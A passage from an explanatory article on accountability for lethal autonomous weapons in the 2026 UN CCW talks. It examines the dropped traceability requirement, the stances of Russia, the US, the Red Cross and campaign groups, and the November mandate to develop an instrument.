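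The deletion doesn't excuse an officer who launches a weapon he knows nothing about, because the existing law of war still requires him to take precautions. The adopted elements also still require that a weapon's anticipated effects can be understood, but not that the officer understands them. The chair explained on 3 September that states can't easily ensure that people understand a weapon, only that understanding it is possible. An army could therefore comply by keeping the test report on file, even if the officer never read it.

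Traceability is the greater loss, because none of the reported elements clearly replaces it. An army could buy drones that keep no record of their decisions and still comply with the text. The lack of records could protect guilty officers, but it could also hurt honest ones. If an officer entered the coordinates of an army depot and the drone strayed to a petrol station, the drone's log might be his only defence. Without it, he could easily become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the drone's error.

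American policy already requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, so the missing word need not change what the Pentagon does. The omission matters more in countries whose armies have no such policy.

### Whose proposal would produce a name?

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reported in March 2026. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their legal obligations.

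Existing law makes someone responsible in the clearest cases, because an officer who knowingly sends a drone to a civilian target has committed a crime, but victims still need evidence to identify him. If each state decides what form human control takes, it can also decide what to record, and Russia has little reason to keep evidence against its own officers. The American proposal might help a little, since other armies could copy Australia's practice of naming an Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI.

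A duty to keep records would be easier to enforce than a ban on intentional attacks, because investigators can show that a record is missing without proving what anybody intended. It would also help in armies that mostly obey the law but make mistakes. Defenders of existing law can reply that a government willing to hide who attacked a petrol station would ignore a new treaty as well, which may be true of Russia in this war.

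By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a narrow majority of its 128 members. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. In a joint paper to the CCW (2025), states ready to negotiate said the draft at that time was a sufficient basis for negotiations, partly because it maintained human responsibility and accountability.

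A treaty would make the rules binding, but it would not necessarily require states to identify an accountable person. If the September elements became a treaty, a state would have to keep weapons under some form of control and human judgement, but it might not have to record who exercised that judgement or tell anyone outside the army.

The Red Cross wants a treaty with stricter rules. It told the negotiators that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It argues that other objects can change status. For example, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

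This proposal would help most in the Zaporizhzhia case. A petrol station is not military by nature, so whoever selected it as a target for an autonomous drone would have broken the rule before the launch. A prosecutor would still need Russian records or a witness to identify that person, but wouldn't need to show what he believed about the station's customers. The rule helps less when the target type is lawful. If a drone searching for tanks destroys an ambulance by mistake, the commander has obeyed the restriction, and investigators still have to find out who tested the software and who chose the road.

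It also has a military disadvantage. An army that uses civilian trucks to carry ammunition makes them lawful targets, but its enemy could no longer attack them with autonomous drones. The Red Cross would presumably accept this, because software can't easily tell a truck carrying ammunition from one carrying bread.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Before the November conference, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch joined the coalition in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

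Keeping the prohibited weapons off the battlefield would prevent some cases in which it is hard to say who should be held accountable. But if meaningful control means being able to intervene during an attack, the coalition's argument overstates how much accountability depends on it. An artillery officer can't recall a shell, but people still hold him accountable for where he aimed it. Human control also doesn't guarantee accountability. The aircraft crew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz had direct control of their weapons, yet Médecins Sans Frontières never got the independent inquiry it asked for.

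### The November mandate

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

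The conference instead gave the expert group two years to produce an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, participants settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used the word "elaborate". The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that the result fell short of repeated appeals to start negotiating binding rules. It also reports that Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

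The change of verb matters less for accountability than for the campaign for a treaty. The experts could still write a clause that requires states to record who authorised each use of an autonomous weapon, the limits on that use and the test evidence behind it, and to keep the record for investigators. Even without legal force, the clause would give other governments a specific record to request after an attack. France has already listed how to implement accountability in practice as a subject for further work, along with testing and the review of modified weapons.

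The states with the most to lose from an outside inquiry can block the clause. In March the chair warned that, without agreement, some countries might make a separate treaty elsewhere. Its members could adopt a much stricter rule on records, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined, so it would not help the families in Zaporizhzhia unless Russia was one of them.
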